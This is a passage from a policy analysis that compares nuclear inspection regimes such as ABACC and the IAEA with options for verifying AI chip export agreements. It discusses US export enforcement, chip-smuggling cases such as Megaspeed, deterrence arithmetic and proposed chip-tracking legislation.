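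Argentina and Brazil went further by inspecting each other. The two rivals had developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection. During the 1980s they revealed these programmes, and their presidents visited each other's plants. In 1991 they founded ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. A further agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), signed that December, lets the IAEA make its own checks.

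These inspectors come from countries with similar technology, so they understand what they see, and each government wants the truth about its neighbour. But their inspections could also expose trade secrets. Brazil screened its centrifuges from view at one plant, and the IAEA accepted a compromise on access in 2004.

Nobody has shown that Argentina or Brazil has diverted nuclear material since 1991. ABACC deserves only part of the credit, because both governments had decided to end their nuclear rivalry before they created it. Two AI powers that still feared each other might never agree to a similar exchange of inspectors. The arrangement would be more realistic between a chip supplier and a friendly partner. The partner's engineers could check the chips for tampering, while the supplier's engineers checked how the lab used them. Both governments might still want a third body to check the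 results, as ABACC's founders did.

### Comparing the inspectors

| Regime | Access | Expertise | Intelligence | Independence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada in India | Joint fuel audit on request | High, as the reactor's designer | Mostly its own inspectors | Low, committed to the project | Saw warning signs in 1968, could not stop the 1974 test |
| Norway in Israel | Heavy water outside the reactor | Little experience of inspection | Little | Low, seller of the water | No inspection after 1961, half the water returned |
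| United States in Israel | Guided visits to Dimona | High | Strong, poorly used | Mixed, a friendly government | Missed the underground plant |
| United States in Taiwan | Pressure for access, alongside the IAEA | High | Informant inside the programme | Mixed, but with great leverage | Stopped the programme |
| IAEA in Iraq before 1991 | Agreed points at declared plants | High in accounting | Relied on states | High | Missed the secret programme |
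| IAEA in North Korea, 1992–93 | Declared plants, refused at two others | High in sampling | American satellite images | High | Exposed a false declaration, could not force entry |
| Euratom | Civil nuclear plants in member states | High | Relies on states | Shared among members, with IAEA checks | Lasting division of work with the IAEA |
| ABACC | Plants in both countries | High, from both industries | Relies on the two states | Each country checks the other | No known diversion |

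The entries in the last column can't be added up as scores, because routine American inspections under more than twenty agreements attracted far less attention than Dimona, and a regime may detect no violations because there were none. From 1970 until the North Korean case, the IAEA found no diversion of material under comprehensive safeguards. That record is consistent with good inspection of honest states, but also with some undetected cheating.

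The cases support narrower conclusions. When Canada relied on a promise with hardly any inspection, India had little need to hide its activities and could argue about the promise's wording. A supplier can reduce this risk before delivery by listing forbidden uses in detail and naming someone to settle disputes. More inspectors would not have helped much, since Canada already knew the important facts.

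Iraq had the opposite problem. Inspectors there had a binding agreement and competent methods, and they accounted reliably for declared material, but they had no practical way to find undeclared material. They needed the right to visit other sites and information about where to look, and more measuring equipment at the same plants would not have helped. The bilateral US-Saudi agreement of 2026 would apparently give the IAEA only limited help in finding undeclared material.

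Norway had a narrow but usable right to inspect, and it did not use it for a quarter of a century. By the time it asked, Israel could say that the water had evaporated or mixed with other stocks. An AI agreement could avoid this by fixing inspection dates in advance and treating a missed inspection as a breach. Logs and camera footage should also be kept for the whole agreement, since a supplier that asks about last year's rentals after the lab has deleted the records will have no way to check the lab's answer.

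The American inspectors at Dimona faced a problem that none of these remedies would solve. They had access, visited repeatedly and asked the right questions, but their visits were predictable and their hosts controlled the route. They would have needed to arrive unannounced, choose which doors to open and see the intelligence their own government had collected.

### Where uranium and AI differ

Nuclear accounting has limits even for uranium and plutonium. OTA found that, with the usual accounting methods, the IAEA appeared unable to assure that it would detect a bomb's worth of plutonium (8 kilograms) going missing each year from a plant that processes much more than 100 tons of spent fuel. Such fuel is roughly 1% plutonium, so 100 tons contain about a ton. Measurement errors can easily hide 8 kilograms, which is less than 1% of that ton.

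But nuclear inspectors can at least calculate whether material is missing, and inspectors counting chips could do the same. This method would not detect the copying of model weights, however good the instruments, because copying leaves nothing missing.

The other great advantage of nuclear inspection is that nuclear work leaves physical traces. The samples in North Korea showed what the plant had done before any inspector came, and inspectors tracking uranium can sometimes make up for a late start. Computation leaves no such traces, so monitoring under an AI agreement has to start before the first job runs.

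Inspectors can also use nuclear material to infer its purpose. A particle of weapons-grade uranium at a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel is strong evidence that something is wrong. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for an AI model, because tests of what it can do don't show what anyone has used it for.

The Additional Protocol is based on a map of the possible routes to a nuclear weapon, and a similar map would also be harder to draw for AI. OTA describes producing the nuclear material as the most difficult step in making a weapon, and it requires plants that take years to build. Training a frontier model is similarly conspicuous, but someone who already has a copy of the weights doesn't need to train one.

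AI has one advantage over the nuclear cases: a supplier can tell its own chips from everyone else's, as long as nobody has extracted the secret keys inside them. A partner lab therefore could not claim to have mixed them up with other chips. In the nuclear cases, plutonium from Canadian fuel was indistinguishable from plutonium from Indian fuel, and Israel could claim that Norway's heavy water had disappeared into a common stock.

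## Whether the inspector will look hard and act on a breach

Canada's inspectors saw warning signs in India but could not get India penalized. An inspector's findings do little to deter a partner lab unless the lab expects someone to act on them.

### When a lab has reason to comply

Suppose a lab gains G from a breach and keeps that gain even if caught. Let d be the chance that an inspector detects the breach, s the chance that someone punishes the lab once the inspector has detected it, and L what the punishment costs the lab. A lab that knows these numbers and cares only about the average outcome has reason to comply if:

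d × s × L > G

In the illustrative figures below, the punishment costs five times what the lab gains, so d × s has to exceed 0.20.

| Chance of detection (d) | Chance of punishment once detected (s) | d × s | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.18 | No |
| 40% | 60% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 100% | 20% | 0.20 | No, the lab breaks even |
| 90% | 23% | 0.207 | Yes |

An inspector who finds 90% of breaches deters less than one who finds 40% if governments usually ignore the first inspector's reports and act on the second's. With the first inspector, raising the chance that a reported breach is punished from 20% to 23% would be enough to deter a lab. Better instruments would not be enough, because even perfect detection would only bring the lab to the point where it expects to break even on a breach.

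Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence. If a lab that keeps its promises still has a chance f of being punished, it loses f × L on average, and the condition becomes (d × s − f) × L > G. With f at 5%, the inspector who scored 0.24 drops to 0.19, and the lab would do better to cheat.

The ratio of loss to gain varies widely between breaches. The hypothetical lab could earn about $12 million a year by renting a barred firm the equivalent of 700 H100 chips, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. If it expected to make $500 million from its next chip deliveries, a 2.5% chance of losing them would outweigh the rent. But a government that wants a copied model for a weapons project may value it more than any future delivery, and it would still have the model after being punished.

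### How much the United States checks

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025. Officials made 54 before the goods were shipped and 1,786 afterwards. These totals cover every kind of controlled export, and BIS gives no separate figure for AI chips alongside them. A check might involve one crate or a whole data centre, so the totals can't be used to work out how many chips officials saw. Nvidia says millions of its controlled chips are in service.

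Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. There were 12 of these officers in June 2025 according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and 11 according to a bill summary on Congress.wiki (2025). Twelve officers would have made about 135 checks each, more than one every two working days. At that pace an officer can confirm that a company exists and has the goods. Testing a random sample of 140 chips at the hypothetical lab and going through its repair records would probably take much longer.

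BIS says it is short of staff. David Peters, who runs its enforcement arm, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that misuse of American technology had clearly outgrown the bureau's resources. He was asking for more money, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but GAO had also found problems. Its *Export Controls* (2025) reports that enforcement positions rose only from 171 to 247 between 2013 and 2024, and that BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016.

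GAO also found that BIS had sometimes removed licence conditions without consulting the departments that had agreed to them. BIS said these conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. For a partner such as Humain, licence conditions may be the only source of inspection rights.

BIS has asked for a much larger inspectorate. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 is $450 million, up from $235 million, and includes 40 export control officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. A larger staff would let officers spend more time at each site, but it wouldn't oblige BIS to punish any breaches they found.

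Penalties are a weakness too. Peters told Congress that the maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. A smuggler whose profit is half the value of the goods risks a fine of four times that profit, so the fine alone deters only if the chance of being caught and punished exceeds 25%. Prison and the loss of future supplies add to the risk, but Peters still considers the fines too low.

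### How smuggling cases came to light

The largest criminal case concerns the Super Micro servers, which the March 2026 indictment values at $2.5 billion. The alleged smugglers used dummies to fool inspectors. In an earlier case, which prosecutors called Operation Gatekeeper, a network allegedly tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China. Savov reports in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* that the smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". The owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty.

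Another case involves a rack of 72 GB300 chips, exactly the amount of hardware the hypothetical lab would need for a small second site. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, legally sent the rack to a customer in Malaysia as a sample in late 2025, and by November 2026 it had turned up in Shanghai. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), financing documents linked the rack to a data centre there, and Gigabyte traced its serial numbers back to the Malaysian buyer. Gigabyte said it had the required permits and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. It has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop supplying that customer if it confirms a breach, but by then someone in Shanghai may have been using the rack for months.

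Journalists exposed a remote-access case in 2025. Four Chinese nationals had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, to use on 300 rented servers with up to 2,400 Nvidia chips. Shilov points out in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country* that this broke no Malaysian law. Network monitoring had no large transfer to detect, because the travellers carried the data by hand. If the chips were H100s, their computing power was more than three times the level at which the November 2026 rule now requires a licence.

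Singapore has also brought charges. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes a case against five people and six companies, two of which allegedly bought 917 servers in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Some servers under investigation passed through Singapore to Malaysia. According to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, Singapore's police are investigating whether they then went to another country, contrary to what the companies had declared.

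Much of the evidence in these cases came from paper trails and people. A supplier can track its own serial numbers well, but it needed Singapore for the customs declarations and a journalist for the Malaysian rentals.

### Seventeen months to blacklist Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing, is the best test of how the United States responds to a suspected export violation. The Commerce and Justice departments explained how they had handled it in a joint statement on November 17, 2026. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up signs of possible diversion. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, American agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed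 and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that same month, which was probably an expensive penalty. The government's penalty came 17 months after the visit. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that Commerce put the company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on November 23, 2026. Megaspeed now needs a licence for American exports and will probably not get one.

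The available evidence doesn't establish that Washington knew of a breach and ignored it. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* summarises a Reuters examination of 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals. The contracts covered $13.3 billion of restricted Nvidia hardware, and some involved a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. But the documents don't identify who used the computing power or show that any hardware reached China.

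Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) repeats a report that US officials found restricted chips in their boxes at a Malaysian site linked to Megaspeed. This is a warning sign because boxed chips are easy to ship elsewhere, though they might have been stored there until a building was finished. More than two years after opening its investigation, the US government had not publicly established what happened to the chips.

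Megaspeed, which is under suspicion, has hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance. Because Megaspeed chose its own auditor, outsiders will need to see the method and the full results before they can rely on the audit.

A country's inspectors might not act on a breach of rules that another country imposed unilaterally. Malaysia's trade ministry visited data centres where a Megaspeed subsidiary was a tenant, but says the visits were routine and did not clear the company. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export advanced American chips, but not to import them. CNA quotes the ministry as saying that Malaysia "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". A Malaysian official who found a breach of American law but not Malaysian law might have no duty to act on it. An agreement that Malaysia had joined could create that duty.

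### Whether other interests slowed enforcement

The most damaging evidence comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said on November 13 that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the blacklist for months. He said the Commerce Department "has the pen", as reported in The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Before November 23, Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025.

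In a letter reported by Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access*, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, argued that the government's 25% fee on certain Nvidia chips sold to China gave it "a perverse financial incentive" to approve exports. She also said that Commerce had suspended its Megaspeed investigation. The fee applies to licensed sales, so it is only indirect evidence about smuggling, but it means that the department policing Nvidia's exports belongs to a government that earns money from some of them.

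Commerce didn't have to wait for a conviction before using the Entity List, which GAO notes covers anyone officials reasonably believe poses a significant risk. Its partial defence is that investigators may have wanted to avoid a public step that could disturb the criminal case after Justice took it over. That explanation is weak, because Megaspeed had known about the investigation since agents interviewed its chief executive.

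Publicity probably mattered more than new evidence in the blacklisting.

Other figures suggest that Commerce is not lenient in general. BIS says penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Civil penalties made up $108 million of the 2025 total, with $95 million from one company, Cadence Design Systems. In February 2026 BIS fined another American company, Applied Materials, $252 million, the most the law allowed. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration.

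These cases suggest that the United States punishes proven illegal sales severely but hesitates when a decision involves its wider policy on China and Nvidia. That policy can also change what counts as a breach. On the day prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s, one of the two smuggled chip types, to selected Chinese customers. A partner lab that expects the rules to loosen may think a breach will matter less by the time anyone discovers it.

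### Two readings of the treatment of the UAE

The United Arab Emirates has kept its easier access to chips while other countries have lost theirs. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that where an Emirati buyer still needs a licence, BIS presumes it will approve the application. BIS said it introduced November's new licence requirements for Singapore and four other countries because the risk of diversion was higher there.

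On one reading, the UAE's easy access to chips is a reward for compliance. Singapore is also a close American partner, so partnership alone doesn't explain why the two are treated differently. G42 gave up Chinese technology, the Emirati government controls its own exports, and BIS says its agreements with the Gulf states impose strong security conditions. Such a reward strengthens deterrence, because a partner with that access has more to lose.

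On the other reading, Washington's interest in the deals has overridden its caution. BIS lists the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia among its achievements of 2025 and calls the two countries "key military allies". If its officers found a serious breach in Abu Dhabi, they would be reporting a failure in an agreement the bureau had claimed as an achievement. The investments and the military relationship would give other parts of the government reasons to settle the matter quietly.

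Both readings may be partly true, and the published rules are consistent with either. Outsiders could judge better if BIS published how many end-use checks it makes in the UAE and what it finds. Its decision on G42's approved status, due by April 2027, will also help. If BIS renews the status after publishing an independent audit, the compliance reading will look much stronger.

### The Chip Security Act

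Congress is close to requiring a form of monitoring that relies less on visits. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill.

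In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include a chip-monitoring measure in the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the measure would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it had passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

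Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But that week Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking is impractical, though it doesn't prove that a determined state couldn't defeat the software.

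The Act would make up for the shortage of inspectors. If the rack that reached Shanghai had been transmitting its location, BIS might have noticed within days that it had moved or stopped transmitting. An officer in Malaysia could then have asked the buyer to show them the rack. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the committee's version would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, which would make it harder for officials to claim later that they hadn't been told.

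Tracking would not reveal barred rentals or force Commerce to act. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the defence package, would address these problems more directly by expanding congressional oversight of chip exports and restricting Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

The Senate has also passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible tip. The deadline would help with tips that officials might otherwise neglect, but it would have done little to speed up the Megaspeed case, which had been under investigation since 2024 without a decision.

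### From an IAEA finding to a sanction

International inspectors have fewer commercial interests than a supplier, but more people have to agree before anyone punishes a breach. IAEA inspectors report to the agency's director general, who informs its board. The board can rule by majority vote that a breach has occurred and report it to the UN Security Council. Sanctions require nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States, and governments then have to enforce them.

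In Iran's case this took more than four years:

1. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites.
2. In June 2003 the director general told the board that Iran had failed to report nuclear material and activities.
3. In September 2005 the board formally found Iran in breach.
4. In February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council.
5. In December 2006 the Council imposed its first sanctions.

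So 27 months passed between the director general's report and the board's finding, and another 15 before sanctions. Blacklisting Megaspeed was quicker, but the United States was acting alone against a company, which is much easier than persuading the Security Council to punish a state. Iran's case also moved slowly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating, and Iran suspended much of its enrichment work for part of that time. A supplier may similarly prefer a quiet correction to a public penalty, but other partners may then conclude that breaches bring little punishment.

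The governments on the IAEA's board have allies to protect too. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and, years earlier, separated a little plutonium. The director general expressed serious concern, but the board made no formal finding of a breach. The leniency was defensible, because South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were minute. Still, the board treated South Korea, an American ally, more gently than Iran, and an AI inspectorate with a board of governments should expect similar politics.

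The IAEA also depends on states for information. Its 2011 report on possible weapons work in Iran drew on material from more than ten governments. States can choose what they share, and some of it may be false. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that documents the United States had given it about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forgeries. An inspectorate that tests its members' claims reduces the risk of wrongful punishment. But the inspectors' independence did not let them control how states used their findings, and the United States invaded Iraq two weeks after the agency reported the forgeries.

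An international inspector also depends on governments for money. The IAEA spends more than €150 million a year on safeguards, roughly double the $87 million that BIS had for export enforcement in 2025. Its member states provide the money, and about a quarter comes from the United States. When the 2015 agreement with Iran created extra work, the agency initially had to ask governments for voluntary contributions. The largest contributors to an AI inspectorate would probably be the countries with the most chips, which are also the suppliers it might have to criticise.

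### Penalties that take effect unless someone stops them

The 2015 agreement with Iran included a way around the veto. If one of the participating powers complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member that had complained could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

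A supplier and its partner could copy this design by agreeing to suspend chip deliveries automatically if the inspector reported a refused visit, a broken seal or missing chips that the lab could not explain within 30 days. Resuming deliveries early would require the consent of both governments and the inspector. The supplier's trade department would then have to justify lifting a penalty instead of imposing one, so delays like the one over Megaspeed would help the offender less.

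The triggers would have to be facts that an inspector can establish with confidence. If a disputed judgment about "weapons research" could stop deliveries, false alarms would cut off honest labs and weaken their reason to comply. Alibaba says that Commerce blacklisted its Singapore subsidiary by mistake, and it plans a legal challenge. An automatic penalty would also need a quick appeal process so that mistakes could be corrected.

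A supplier government that wanted the sale badly enough could still change its law or withdraw from the arrangement, as the United States withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018. But it would have to do so openly, and other states would know that it had overruled the inspector. For the hypothetical lab, the automatic rule would make punishment more likely after a missing rack or a refused visit. It would help much less with a copied model, because the inspector might never have a finding to report.
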